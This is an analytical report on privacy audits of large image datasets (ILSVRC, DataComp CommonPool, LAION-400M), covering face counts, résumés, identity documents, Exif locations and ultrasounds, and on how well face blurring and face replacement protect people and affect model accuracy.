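Faces are most common in the category "bridegroom", where 97.5% of the pictures have at least one. That is one of the three people categories, but the figure is also above 90% for "volleyball" and "military uniform", which are supposed to be objects. In 106 categories more than half of the pictures have faces, and in 216 more than a quarter do.

Yang and colleagues also grouped some of the categories and found faces in 59% of clothing pictures, 48% of musical instrument pictures and 35% of wheeled vehicle pictures, but in fewer than 2% of bird and insect pictures.

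The lowest figure, 0.1%, is for the rock beauty, a saltwater fish. But FaceBoxes found faces in about 60% of the pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, presumably those of anglers holding up their catch. Dulhanty and Wong report that their software labelled 92% of the people in the tench pictures as male and 88% of those in the golden retriever pictures as female. A category can therefore contain many people because of how they like to be photographed, even if its name gives little indication of this.

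### Why the published shares differ

Prabhu and Birhane put the "prevalence rate" of people in ILSVRC at 7.6% with InsightFace and 10.3% with the earlier count. Yang and colleagues give 17%, but these percentages do not measure the same thing.

The census calculates the number of people per hundred pictures. For InsightFace, it divides 101,070 people by 1,331,167 training and validation pictures, and for FaceBoxes, 132,201 people by 1,281,167 training pictures. This rate can mislead. A dataset with one photograph of ten people and nine photographs of empty chairs would score 100%, even though only one picture in ten shows people. The 17% is the share of pictures with at least one face. The table gives both measures for all three counts.

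| Method | Pictures searched | Pictures with a face | Faces | Share of pictures with a face | Faces per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 1,331,167 | 83,436 | 101,070 | 6.3% | 7.6 |
| FaceBoxes | 1,281,167 | about 105,000 | 132,201 | 8.2% | 10.3 |
| Rekognition and workers | 1,431,093 | 243,198 | 562,626 | 17.0% | 39.3 |

The gap between Yang and colleagues' results and InsightFace's is larger than the published percentages suggest. They found faces in 2.7 times the share of pictures that InsightFace did, and about five times as many faces per picture.

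The three counts also covered different images. Yang and colleagues' total is only 74 short of the training, validation and test images combined, so they almost certainly included the 100,000 test images, which the other two counts left out. This can't explain the gap, because even if every test image had a face in it, 143,198 of the remaining images, or 10.8%, would too. The test images come from the same kinds of source as the validation images, so the share with faces is probably close to 17% as well.

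Human checking doesn't explain much of the gap either. In the 20 difficult categories, the corrections removed a net 85 wrong boxes and recovered only 24 missed faces, which lowered the total. Those categories aren't typical, but Yang and colleagues also say that missed faces were rare and that most pictures needed no correction. Checking made the count more accurate, but it is unlikely to have made it several times larger.

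The remaining possible explanation is that the detectors missed faces. In pictures where InsightFace found any faces, it found 1.2 on average, compared with 2.3 in the corrected count. This would be expected if it usually caught the main face and missed smaller ones in the background. Dulhanty and Wong's cut-off of 0.9 would have had a similar effect, since small or blurry faces tend to get lower scores. Their detector did very well on a standard test, with an average precision of 95.5%, but it may not have done as well on ImageNet.

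Prabhu and Birhane took the agreement between InsightFace and FaceBoxes as support for a figure between 7.6% and 10.3%. Across the thousand categories, the two detectors' face counts had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This shows only that the detectors tended to find many faces in the same categories and few in the same categories. Both could miss most of the background faces, making their counts far too low, and the correlation could still be nearly perfect.

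An earlier estimate also hinted that the figure might be higher. The curators of Tiny Images, a dataset of 79 million pictures, had estimated that 23% of them showed people. They withdrew the dataset in 2020 after the census criticised its offensive labels. The two collections are not directly comparable, because Tiny Images used far more of WordNet's nouns, including many words for kinds of people.

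The best of the three estimates of the share of ILSVRC pictures with a visible face is 17%, because it comes with a published error check and uses a detector chosen to miss as few faces as possible. The lower figures still show how much a count depends on the software.

### Guessing age and gender

The estimates of age and gender are much less reliable than the face counts. InsightFace labelled 27% of the people it found as women, while Dulhanty and Wong's software put the share at 42% on mostly the same pictures. Some of this 15-point gap may come from the two detectors finding different faces. Across categories, the correlation between the two methods was 0.72 for gender and 0.57 for age, compared with 0.97 for the number of people.

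Before using their gender model on ImageNet, Dulhanty and Wong tested it on photographs of members of parliament. It classified every man correctly but misclassified nearly a third of the darker-skinned women as men. They wrote that the model's ImageNet labels would be biased, and published the labels as a baseline for better models to improve on.

The age model had a similar problem. It estimated that 7% of the faces in the ILSVRC training images belonged to people under 15, but in tests its average error for that age group was nearly nine years, so it is not much use for counting children. The hand-made list of 30 categories is better evidence that the dataset includes children.

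Prabhu and Birhane agreed with earlier critics that judging someone's gender from a photograph is "scientifically flawed" and open to abuse, and they acknowledged a "moral paradox" in using software that does this for an ethical audit. They asked others to repeat the work with better tools. Their doubts also apply to the hand search, because the volunteers looked at pictures chosen partly by the estimated gender of the people in each category.

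Face detectors may be biased. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), written as the ImageNet team prepared to remove many of the dataset's person categories, describes trying face detectors before labelling people's skin colour, gender and age. The team had human workers label the pictures instead, because a detector that finds one group more easily than another would distort the results. The same bias would matter for blurring, since people whose faces the software missed would stay visible. Yang and colleagues hoped their workers would partly correct this, but their error check compares categories, not skin colours, so it can't show how well that worked.

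### What a face count misses

A face count leaves out anyone whose face isn't visible, such as somebody walking away from the camera, even if a tattoo or a name on their shirt would identify them. Some later researchers have therefore marked whole people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), for example, provides a box and a caption for each person in a large web-scraped collection. Yang and colleagues point to an earlier project that had labelled pictures with 42 kinds of private information, including names and addresses, but they started with faces because faces are so common and marking everything else might not be feasible yet.

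The number of faces also differs from the number of people, because the same person can be counted more than once. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) shows that identical pictures appear in the training and validation sets, so a face in one of them is counted twice. The same bride may also appear in several photographs from one wedding. Working out how many individuals the 562,626 faces represent would require matching the faces to each other. That would mean running face recognition on people who never agreed to be in the dataset, so it may be better that none of these studies did it.

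The total also doesn't measure how many of the people could be identified. A blurry spectator in the back row of a stadium counts the same as a woman photographed close up on a beach, although a face search would be far more likely to find the woman. While 17% of the pictures need some attention, the share that would lead to a name is probably much smaller.

These counts all cover ILSVRC, which has about a tenth of the pictures in the full ImageNet. Dulhanty and Wong also ran their software on 1.18 million pictures from the full dataset's person categories and planned to extend it to the remaining millions. Much larger collections have to rely on automatic detection alone, which can miss many faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 100 million pictures of faces in DataComp CommonPool have no box around the face.

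## Searching samples of web-scraped datasets for names, documents and locations

Much of the identifying information in a web-scraped collection is text, so counting faces covers only part of the problem. Software can search captions, documents shown in images and Exif tags for this text, but it makes so many mistakes that people have to check what it finds, and nobody can check billions of pictures by hand.

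Researchers have made these searches manageable by limiting either how much of a dataset they search or what they look for. Hong and colleagues searched a thousandth of DataComp CommonPool for many kinds of information. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched all of LAION-400M, a smaller collection from the makers of LAION-5B, for only pregnancy ultrasounds.

### Reading the text in 12.8 million samples

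The small version of CommonPool contains 12.8 million samples selected at random from the full 12.8 billion. Hong and colleagues downloaded this version in April 2025 with the default settings, so they got roughly what an ordinary user would have got that month, without the images whose links no longer worked.

The researchers then needed to extract the text in the images. Optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which convert pictured text into ordinary text, are mostly designed for documents and handwriting, not screenshots and product photos. The researchers therefore transcribed the text in 100 random CommonPool images and compared four free programs on them. The best, PaddleOCR, found 68% of the words, and 57% of the words it produced were correct. Tesseract found only 18%.

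Next they ran the captions and the extracted text through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for names, addresses, card numbers and similar information. It matches patterns, such as the format of a credit card number, and uses software trained to recognise names in running text. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million pictures. It also flagged government ID numbers in about 4,100 captions and 2,800 pictures. Many of these flags were wrong, because the tool often flags random strings of digits or letters as ID or account numbers.

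For this reason the researchers used Presidio and keyword searches only to choose which samples to examine. They checked the flagged samples themselves and counted only those they could confirm. This removes most of the samples flagged by mistake, but it doesn't catch anything the software missed, because nobody looks at the samples that weren't flagged. The analysis was also limited to English, so a German résumé headed "Lebenslauf" would probably not have turned up.

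### Passports, bank cards and captions

The pictures they confirmed included US driver's licences, Social Security numbers, passports from various countries, and credit cards with the holder's full name and security code. They also found birth certificates, mainly of celebrities, although US states often make those public. A few samples showed fake documents, with captions about how to generate or buy card numbers.

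Hong and colleagues don't give a total for identity documents, although this is the finding people are most likely to quote. Their sample still suggests that the full dataset contains more than a handful, because a random thousandth of it would otherwise be unlikely to include several kinds of identity document.

Many of the documents were on image-hosting sites, which made it hard to tell whether the owner had posted them or somebody had leaked them. The researchers traced one military document showing a person's Social Security number to a social media account in that person's name, but CommonPool linked to a copy on a different site. Deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

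Before printing these pictures in the paper, the researchers hid faces, replaced personal details, reworded captions and added false details so that readers could not find the people by searching. As with Prabhu and Birhane's face searches, outsiders therefore can't check the individual examples, but here they can repeat the search because the dataset and most of the tools are free.

The audit also looked for captions and text within images that linked a full name to someone's religion, race or sexual orientation. The researchers confirmed 142 such samples, all but three of which showed a face. Race or ethnicity appeared in 81, religion in 42 and sexual orientation in 22, with a few samples counted in more than one category. Many of the people named were celebrities, or religious leaders whose faith is public, but others were not well known. One caption named a high school student at a queer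 event. The picture came from a news article for which the student had given an interview and supplied the photo, which is a much narrower consent than agreeing to be in a training dataset.

Celebrities were far easier to count. The researchers searched for the names of about 48,000 well-known living people and found matches in about 113,000 samples. This was mostly a text search, so some matches may refer to other people with the same name.

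### Children's records

A keyword search found children's birth certificates and passports, and a picture of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs, and the parents may well have agreed to have them published there.

The researchers looked at websites made for children, starting with about 500 that the internet company Cloudflare classes as safe for kids. These supplied nearly 13,000 samples, but the pictures were mainly of toys and cartoons, and a third came from a single forum about radio-controlled models. The researchers then turned to 52 sites in programmes that certify compliance with COPPA, the American law on collecting personal information from children under 13. They checked all 315 pictures in the sample from these sites and found a child's face in 14 and a name in 14.

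From this they estimate that the full CommonPool has between 272,000 and 358,000 samples from the certified sites. Most of the 315 pictures showed neither a face nor a name, so this is not a count of children. The same calculation for the 14 children's faces gives about 14,000, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8,000 to 23,000.

Human Rights Watch found pictures of children on family blogs and school pages, so searching children's websites is a poor way to find them. A random sample would be better, and Hong and colleagues had already drawn one of 100,000 pictures to test CommonPool's face blurring. Among the pictures in which the software missed every face, 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Each sampled picture represents 128,000 in the full dataset, which would therefore contain about 6 million such pictures. This estimate excludes children in pictures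 where the software found a face.

### From 3,770 search results to 168 people

The audit counted résumés most carefully. The researchers searched the text in the pictures for "resume", "curriculum vitae", "cv" and "cover letter", and excluded samples with filler such as "lorem ipsum". Of the 3,770 results, 3,634 downloaded. The researchers then removed any that were illegible, were not résumés or cover letters, or clearly described an invented person, which left 805 documents.

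Because a convincing résumé can be a template with a made-up name, the researchers searched for each person online. They accepted a match only if a LinkedIn profile, news story or similar page gave the same name and shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. They found matches for 168. Some of the other 637 may also be real people who have a private profile or none at all.

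Most of the 168 documents gave contact details such as a phone number or an email address, and 112 included a physical address. Eleven of the physical addresses were explicitly home addresses, six were work addresses, and the rest were unspecified. Some résumés had a photograph, a date of birth, or a passport or driver's licence number. Some mentioned the person's religion, disability or criminal record.

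The résumés also contained information about other people, including referees' contact details, a father's name and children's dates of birth. One could argue that people who post a résumé have accepted some loss of privacy, since they presumably want employers to read it, but that argument is much weaker for their children.

Three image servers, belonging to Bing, Pinterest and the document-sharing site SlideShare, supplied 134 of the 168 résumés. Twenty of the résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. At least some owners had probably posted their résumé in one place and did not know about the other copies.

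### Projecting from the sample to the whole dataset

The 12.8 million samples are a random thousandth of CommonPool. Multiplying the 168 résumés that match a real person by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 such résumés in the whole dataset.

Because of sampling error, another random thousandth would have contained a slightly different number of résumés. Because résumés are so rare, the standard error of the count is roughly its square root, which for 168 is about 13. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 25, in each direction, from roughly 143 to 193. Multiplying by 1,000 and rounding outwards gives the range of 142,000 to 194,000 that Hong and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper, in June 2025.

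The current version gives a wider range, from 136,000 to 200,000, although the count of 168 has not changed. The researchers now widen every interval with a Bonferroni correction, because a study that gives several intervals has more chances for one of them to miss the true value. For the paper's three intervals, the correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.4, so the interval around the count of 168 extends about 31 in each direction instead of 25.

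Even the wider interval covers only sampling error. It does not allow for résumés the OCR program couldn't read, résumés in other languages, or people without a public profile. The researchers also found résumé-related words in the captions of about 14,000 more samples, which they did not have time to check. All of these would raise the total, so they treat 136,000 as a minimum. If most of the 637 unmatched documents belong to real people, the true number is several times higher.

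The projection counts pictures, however, and some people's résumés are in the dataset more than once, so the audit does not quite support the phrase "136,000 individuals' resumes" in the legal part of the paper.

### Why the news reports had larger numbers

Guo (2025) wrote in *A major AI training data set contains millions of examples*, a July article for MIT Technology Review, that CommonPool probably includes millions of images of passports, credit cards, birth certificates and other such documents. According to *Major AI training data set contains millions of examples of personal data*, beSpacific's partial repost of the article, the researchers found thousands of validated identity documents and "over 800 validated job application documents", confirmed through LinkedIn and other searches.

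The first version of the paper already gave both 805 and 168, so the later revision does not explain the difference. The article seems to have combined the two stages of the search. The researchers found over 800 legible documents but had confirmed only 168 of them through LinkedIn and similar pages.

The claim about identity documents is harder to assess because neither version of the paper gives a count. The researchers may have given the reporter an unpublished figure, or the thousands may come from Presidio's automatic flags, which are about the right number but include many false positives. Either way, the estimate of millions is the smaller figure multiplied by 1,000, so it can be no more reliable than that figure. The figure of 136,000 résumés is better to quote because the paper shows how the researchers arrived at it.

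### Locations in Exif tags

About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location entry in their Exif tags. CommonPool's download tool had garbled these entries, so Hong and colleagues re-extracted the tags from a random 5,000 of the pictures. The tags gave a precise latitude and longitude for 28.6% of these pictures. About 6% of the pictures with precise coordinates also had a full name in their tags (the paper gives both 6.1% and 5.9%).

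The paper does not project these figures to the whole dataset, but they can be projected in the same way as the résumé figures. If 28.6% of the 102,000 pictures have precise coordinates, about 29,000 pictures in the sample and 29 million in CommonPool would have them. Nearly 2 million of those would also have a name. Using a second, smaller sample adds an uncertainty of about 1.3 percentage points either way to the 28.6%.

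The number of people this exposes is less clear. Coordinates may reveal a home address if the photo was taken in someone's kitchen, but they reveal nothing private if it was taken at a famous bridge. The names come mostly from the tags for the camera's owner and the artist, so they often belong to the photographer rather than the person in the picture, and some are company or studio names. Family photos are probably the worst case, because the photographer may well live with the people in them.

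The garbled entries offer little protection, since a user who has the image addresses can extract the tags again, as the researchers did.

### Finding ultrasounds among 400 million pictures

LAION-400M has 400 million image-text pairs in English, which its curators took from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2021. Lohanimit and colleagues looked for ultrasounds because a scan often has the patient's name, the hospital and the date printed on it, and because many parents post their scans online, usually to share the news with family and friends.

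The researchers could search LAION-400M for ultrasounds without looking at the pictures directly, because a model called CLIP had already turned each picture into a list of numbers. Similar pictures have similar lists. At first the researchers searched for pictures whose lists resembled those of 22 example ultrasounds or 100 written descriptions. In tests, this was right only 77% of the time with the examples and 83% with the descriptions, possibly because CLIP also produces similar lists for ultrasounds and pictures of babies or pregnant women.

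They did much better with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to separate one kind of picture from another. To train and test it, they collected 9,900 pictures from the web, half of them pregnancy ultrasounds. They scraped other people's scans without asking, which they acknowledge is sensitive, and say they will not share the pictures and will delete them when the project ends. The best classifier was right 97.3% of the time on a test set of 990 pictures. It missed 4.0% of the ultrasounds (20 pictures) and wrongly accepted 1.4% of the other pictures (7 pictures).

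The 1.4% rate of wrongly accepted pictures can't be typical of LAION-400M. At that rate, the classifier would have flagged more than 5 million of the 400 million pictures, but it flagged only 1,364. The rate was probably higher in the test because the researchers had deliberately included difficult pictures, such as ultrasounds of other parts of the body, whereas almost nothing in LAION-400M looks like an ultrasound. The miss rate may also differ from the test's 4.0%, and could be higher if the dataset's ultrasounds are more varied than those in the test.

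The researchers checked for missed ultrasounds by taking a million pictures from LAION-400M and examining the 1,872 rejected ones that scored closest to the classifier's cutoff. None was a pregnancy ultrasound. This is reassuring about the borderline cases, but a million pictures is a small sample for something so rare, since the classifier flagged only about three per million in the whole dataset. Even with no misses in a million random pictures, the true rate of misses could still be as high as three per million, by the usual 95% standard. That would be 1,200 missed ultrasounds across the dataset, nearly as many as the classifier found.

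Duplicate-detection software reduced the 1,364 pictures to 1,045, and a manual check reduced them to 833. The researchers describe all 531 discarded pictures as duplicates.

Relatively few of the 833 pictures were the plain black-and-white scans the researchers had expected. The largest group, 120 pictures, showed expectant parents, often holding a scan. Another 82 showed mostly frames and keepsake boxes, 67 showed baby-shower invitations and 33 showed ultrasound machines. Nearly half did not fit into any group.

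### Counting the names and dates

To find private information in these pictures, the researchers enlarged the smallest ones, rotated pictures to straighten tilted text, and read the text with Tesseract. Tesseract may not have been the best choice, since it did badly on Hong and colleagues' web pictures. They then used LLaVA-NeXT, a model that handles both pictures and text, to correct the results, and Presidio to pick out names, locations, dates and times, and phone numbers.

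This produced 677 items from the 833 pictures, or 1,193 counting duplicate pictures. The paper's abstract mentions "thousands of entities of private information", which is an exaggeration even with the duplicates.

Two of the researchers also went through 200 of the pictures by hand to measure the software's precision (the share of the items it found that were correct) and recall (the share of the real items that it found). They accepted near matches because OCR often gets a letter or two wrong. The table gives their results, with a rough estimate of the true number of items in the last column.

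| Type of information | Unique items found | Precision | Recall | Estimated true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 228 | 0.62 | 0.35 | about 400 |
| Locations | 120 | 0.50 | 0.67 | about 90 |
| Dates and times | 299 | 0.70 | 0.60 | about 350 |
| Phone numbers | 30 | 0.58 | 0.70 | about 25 |
| Total | 677 | | | about 870 |

The estimate multiplies the number of items found by the precision to remove false positives, then divides by the recall to account for false negatives. For names, 228 × 0.62 is about 141 correct items. If those are 35% of the names in the pictures, there should be about 400. The estimate is rough, especially for phone numbers, because the test covered only 200 pictures.

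The software was weakest at detecting names. It recognised "Chole" as a name but missed "Jessica", and it found far fewer names than there are. Lohanimit and colleagues warn that the true number may be higher. For locations and phone numbers, false positives outnumber misses, so those counts are probably too high. Only about 430 of all 677 items are likely to be correct.

Hong and colleagues checked each résumé by hand, so their remaining errors are almost all omissions, and the true number is very likely higher than their estimate. But an automatic count that nobody has checked item by item can be wrong in either direction. The ultrasound audit covered the whole dataset, so it has no sampling error, but its count of private information is still less certain than the résumé estimate.

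The software found at least one item in 191 of the 833 pictures, or 23%. It found more than one type of information in 86 pictures and all four types in 18. These combinations matter more than the totals, because a full name with a hospital and a date may be enough to find the patient.

Baby-shower invitations are particularly revealing because they usually give a name, an address, a date and a phone number. But companies that sell invitations also show samples on their websites, with invented names and addresses. Some of the pictures of expectant parents are probably stock photos, since "stock" is among the most common words in their captions. Lohanimit and colleagues write that "these are real individuals", and many of them surely are, but the paper does not describe any attempt to match the names to people, which Hong and colleagues did for the résumés. Some of the 191 pictures may therefore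 contain nobody's private information.

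## Tests of face blurring

The ImageNet team marked the faces in ILSVRC so that it could hide them. Because hiding a face removes information from the picture, Yang and colleagues thoroughly tested how much this would hurt the dataset's main use, which is teaching software to recognise objects. They left it to other studies to test how well hiding faces protects the people in the pictures.

### Two ways to hide a face

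Overlaying replaces everything in the box around each face with a flat patch, here a grey that is the average colour of the training pictures. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which removes fine details such as the shape of an eye but keeps the broad pattern of light and dark.

For the blurred version, Yang and colleagues first enlarged each box by a tenth of its diagonal on every side. Then they blurred a copy of the whole picture, with a blur radius of a tenth of the largest face box's diagonal. To combine the copy with the original they used a mask, which has the value 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside. They blurred the mask as well, to avoid hard edges:

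new picture = blurred mask × blurred copy + (1 − blurred mask) × original

Where the blurred mask is close to 1, only the blurred copy shows. Where it is 0.5, the two pictures contribute equally.

This has a drawback in pictures with faces of very different sizes. The largest face sets the blur radius, and a large radius spreads a small face's mask so thinly that its value falls well below 1, even at the centre. By this formula, a square box a tenth as wide as the largest would have a mask value of only about 0.12 at its centre, leaving the face almost as clear as before. Many such faces are too small to identify anyway, but overlaying doesn't have this problem.

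### The effect on accuracy

The researchers trained 15 image-recognition networks, from AlexNet, which won the ILSVRC contest in 2012, to the much deeper ResNet152. They trained each network separately on the original, blurred and overlaid pictures, and tested it on pictures treated the same way. They trained each network three times on each type of picture, for a total of 135 training runs.

The contest's official score is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the network's five best guesses. On average it was 89.1% with the original pictures, 88.6% with the blurred ones and 88.4% with the overlaid ones. No network lost more than 0.7 percentage points to blurring or 1.0 to overlaying. The paper's headline figure, a drop of at most 1.0%, refers to this score. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, fell by up to 1.0 points with blurring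 and 1.2 with overlaying. (The Yang and colleagues project page still gives a maximum of 0.68, from an earlier version of the paper.)

The average drop is so small partly because 83% of the pictures have no faces, so neither method changes them. If the whole loss came from the other 17%, top-5 accuracy on those pictures would still have fallen only modestly, by a little over 2 points with blurring and about 4 with overlaying.

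Blurring lowered top-5 accuracy much more in some categories, by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. People hold or wear all three on their faces, and face boxes cover between 25% and 31% of the area of these objects on average, so blurring the face also blurs part of the object. Across all categories, this overlap correlated moderately (0.46) with the loss of top-5 accuracy. Accuracy also fell more when more of the picture was blurred, by an average of 0.3 points in categories with less than 1% blurred and 4.0 points in those with 8% or more.

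With blurred pictures, top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 percentage points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although few pictures of either breed show a human face. The breeds look so alike that a network's choice between them is almost arbitrary. Networks trained on the original pictures tended to predict "Eskimo dog", while those trained on blurred pictures tended to predict "Siberian husky". Top-5 accuracy, which allows both answers, changed by less than half a percentage point for either breed.

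VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact on accuracy* made the losses sound worse, reporting that blurring can reduce accuracy by 13% to 60%, depending on the category. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, where the largest loss given for a named category is 13.9 points, for "projectile". Networks confuse "projectile" with "missile", just as they confuse the two dogs with each other.

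### Faces in the real world and other tasks

Models trained on blurred pictures will be used on pictures with ordinary faces, so Yang and colleagues also tested networks trained on blurred pictures with the original validation pictures. Top-5 accuracy was 0.67 points lower on average than for networks trained on the originals, and the largest loss was about 1 point. For 24 networks trained on original pictures and tested on blurred ones, the average loss was also 0.7 points. Covering the faces with bright red, green or blue patches lowered these networks' average accuracy by up to 1.5 points.

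Many researchers use ILSVRC only as a first stage of training. They take a network that has already learned from it and train it further on a smaller dataset for their own task, which is called transfer learning. Yang and colleagues tried this with four tasks:

- For recognising objects in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in 10 categories, blurring made almost no difference. ResNet18, for example, scored 96.1% whether its first-stage pictures were original, blurred or overlaid.
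- For recognising 397 kinds of scene in a dataset called SUN, no network lost more than 0.8 points with blurring. One lost 1.9 with overlaying.
- For finding objects in PASCAL VOC, the scores were 79.4 with original pictures, 79.3 with blurred and 79.4 with overlaid. The score for finding people did not fall either.
- For describing faces in CelebA, such as whether someone is smiling or wearing glasses, six of the eight networks did at least as well after blurred training as after original training. The other two lost 3.1 and 4.8 points.

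The CelebA result is the least certain. The researchers used only 5,000 pictures, and one network did worse after pretraining on the original images than with no pretraining, which suggests that the scores are noisy. The other three tasks give good evidence that researchers who use ILSVRC to recognise objects and scenes don't need the faces. But the networks are all fairly old designs, and the experiments don't cover models that learn from captions, which might depend more on the people in a picture.

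### What ImageNet offers now

On 11 March 2021 the ImageNet team announced that it had built a version of ILSVRC with blurred faces and was releasing the face annotations. The dataset's creators told VentureBeat that they planned to replace the original version with the blurred one.

This replacement does not seem to have happened. In April 2026 the challenge page on ImageNet's site still listed the original image archives, and in June the public download page directed users to Kaggle for ILSVRC without mentioning blurring. Luccioni and Crawford describe the blurred version as available on the site alongside the earlier ones, and the project page still links to its code and data. However, researchers who follow the link to Kaggle may never learn that a blurred version exists.

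Researchers can easily ignore an optional version of a dataset. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 published models trained on versions of the full ImageNet and found that only one used the 2021 edition, from which the team had removed most of the person categories. Twenty of the models dated from after its release. Removing those categories was a different change to a different part of ImageNet, but there is little reason to expect researchers to switch to blurred pictures any faster, especially if they want to compare their results with older ones.

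Someone could also use the face annotations to cut out faces instead of hiding them as the team intended, because the annotations give the position of every marked face and the unblurred pictures are still in circulation.

### The complaint about credit

In their 2020 census, Prabhu and Birhane had suggested blurring faces, but the first version of the team's paper did not cite them. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, they accused the team of "systematic erasure of related critical work" and said this work might well have led to the changes. They also described several attempts to reach the team and a talk Prabhu gave at Stanford in spring 2020, at an event that included Fei-Fei Li, one of ImageNet's founders. AI Business' *Researchers blur faces in seminal ImageNet dataset; object recognition algorithms maintain accuracy* quotes Birhane calling the omission part of "a pattern of erasure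 of Black women's work".

Olga Russakovsky, who co-wrote the paper, replied that an updated version would cite the census. The final paper cites it and credits Prabhu and Birhane with discussing ImageNet's privacy problems and proposing face obfuscation as a possible solution. It still doesn't cite ImageNet Roulette, a web project critical of ImageNet that Prabhu and Birhane had also named. Russakovsky's reply did not address their account of trying to contact the team. VentureBeat asked for further comment but received none.

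### Blurring 12.8 billion pictures

The curators of DataComp CommonPool also blurred faces, but they couldn't pay people to check billions of pictures, so they relied on a face detector called SCRFD. In their own comparison, SCRFD found 90.5% of faces, and 75.9% of its detections were correct. Amazon Rekognition found 93.8% of faces, and 86.1% of its detections were correct. Hong and colleagues think the curators probably chose SCRFD because it is fast and free.

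CommonPool is a table of URLs, so the download script blurs the images on each user's computer, using the published coordinates of the detected faces. Blurring is the default, but a user can turn it off by changing a parameter. As with ImageNet, the coordinates also make it easy to extract the faces. Blurring therefore protects people only from users who accept the default settings.

To find out how many faces SCRFD had missed, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random pictures. SCRFD had found a face in about 25,000 of them, and Rekognition found one in about 19,000. Rekognition found a face in 1,445 pictures where SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854, while 357 showed drawings or cartoons and 234 had no face.

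The projection to the full dataset is simple:

854 ÷ 100,000 = 0.854% of pictures

0.00854 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million pictures

The same calculation as for the résumés gives an interval of 854 plus or minus about 70 pictures in the sample, or roughly 100 to 118 million in CommonPool. Hong and colleagues report 100 to 119 million.

This is a minimum, because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed. It also leaves out about 1,500 pictures in which SCRFD found at least one face but Rekognition found more. Some of these pictures probably have unblurred faces in the background.

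SCRFD did reasonably well, despite the figure of a hundred million. It missed faces in 854 pictures, only about one in twenty of those with faces. In a collection this large, even a miss rate of 1% would leave tens of millions of pictures with unblurred faces.

Most of the missed faces were small, with boxes of less than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20). It would be hard to identify someone from a face that size alone. But the researchers also found many clear, high-quality faces, and screenshots of profile pictures with the person's full name beside them. Of the 854 pictures, 52 had a name in the caption or the image and 155 had a location. By the same calculation as before, CommonPool has nearly 7 million pictures with an unblurred face and a name, and about 20 million with an unblurred face and a location, though these estimates are rougher because the counts are small.

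The detector may also protect some groups less well than others. Hong and colleagues compared 400 pictures with missed faces and 400 with detected ones. The missed faces were smaller and darker on average, and Rekognition estimated that they were younger. Darker pixels could come from poor lighting or darker skin, and the comparison can't distinguish between these causes.

The detector also missed some of the people most at risk from being identified. Of the 139 pictures of faces whose text linked a full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation, it left 20 (14%) unmarked.

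### What remains after blurring

Even if a detector found every face and nobody turned the blurring off, CommonPool's captions and image addresses would still lead to people as easily as before. ImageNet's blurred pictures don't come with captions or addresses, but anyone with the old archive could find the originals. A reverse image search might also find them on the web, since the rest of each picture is unchanged.

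Clothes, companions and surroundings can also reveal who someone is when their face is hidden. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which software identified people with hidden faces, and say that hiding faces offers no formal guarantee of privacy. Their main worry about their own work was that it might give the impression of such a guarantee.

Software can also recognise some faces through the blur. Schneier on Security's *Using Neural Networks to Identify Blurred Faces* (2016) describes a test in which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Cornell University trained neural networks to identify blurred and pixelated faces and objects, which the networks sometimes did more consistently than people. This is strong evidence that blur leaves usable information in a face, but weaker evidence about the risk to a stranger in ImageNet. A network trained on pictures of known people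 only has to choose among those people, while someone searching for a stranger has to consider millions.

Tech Policy Press' *AI can rebuild blurred faces so how do we protect people now* argues that the danger has grown, because developers now train recognition systems to cope with poor images, and image generators are good at turning blur into a clear picture. The recognition systems are more worrying, because an image generator fills in missing details with plausible ones, and the face it produces may look convincing but belong to nobody. The article does not test either kind of system on a dataset.

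CommonPool's curators trained models on the dataset with and without blurred faces, and the two kinds performed about equally well on their benchmarks, which agrees with the ImageNet results. But Hong and colleagues note that the models trained on blurred faces could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance. The curators suggest that these models may have learned from other parts of the picture, or from faces that the detector missed. This leakage is much milder than identifying someone, but it shows that blurring doesn't remove everything a face was likely to reveal.

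Overlaying seems better than blurring for protecting privacy in an object dataset. It leaves no trace of the face inside the box, and in Yang and colleagues' tests it lowered top-5 accuracy by only about 0.3 points more than blurring did.

### Replacing people instead of hiding them

Newer methods, such as DeepPrivacy2 and FaceAnonSimple, detect faces or bodies and replace them with generated ones. *Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) tries to rewrite anything private in the picture, including documents, posters and signs.

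In their method, a model that handles both pictures and text checks each image against a list of private details. If it finds any, it writes two captions, one that describes the whole scene and one that leaves the private details out. A language model then uses the second caption to write an editing instruction with invented details, and an image generator edits the picture to match. The edit is meant to keep the original layout.

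Dinh and Jin trained classifiers on the edited pictures and tested them on unedited ones, using Caltech101, a dataset of objects, and MIT Indoor67, a dataset of indoor scenes. They measured privacy partly by scoring how similar the faces and the readable text were before and after editing. A score of 1 means no change, and lower is better. The table gives results for one image generator, FlowEdit, with two kinds of instruction.

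| Training pictures | Accuracy, Caltech101 | Accuracy, Indoor67 | Face similarity, Indoor67 | Text similarity, Indoor67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 83.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 94.6% | 84.0% | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| FaceAnonSimple | 94.8% | 84.0% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
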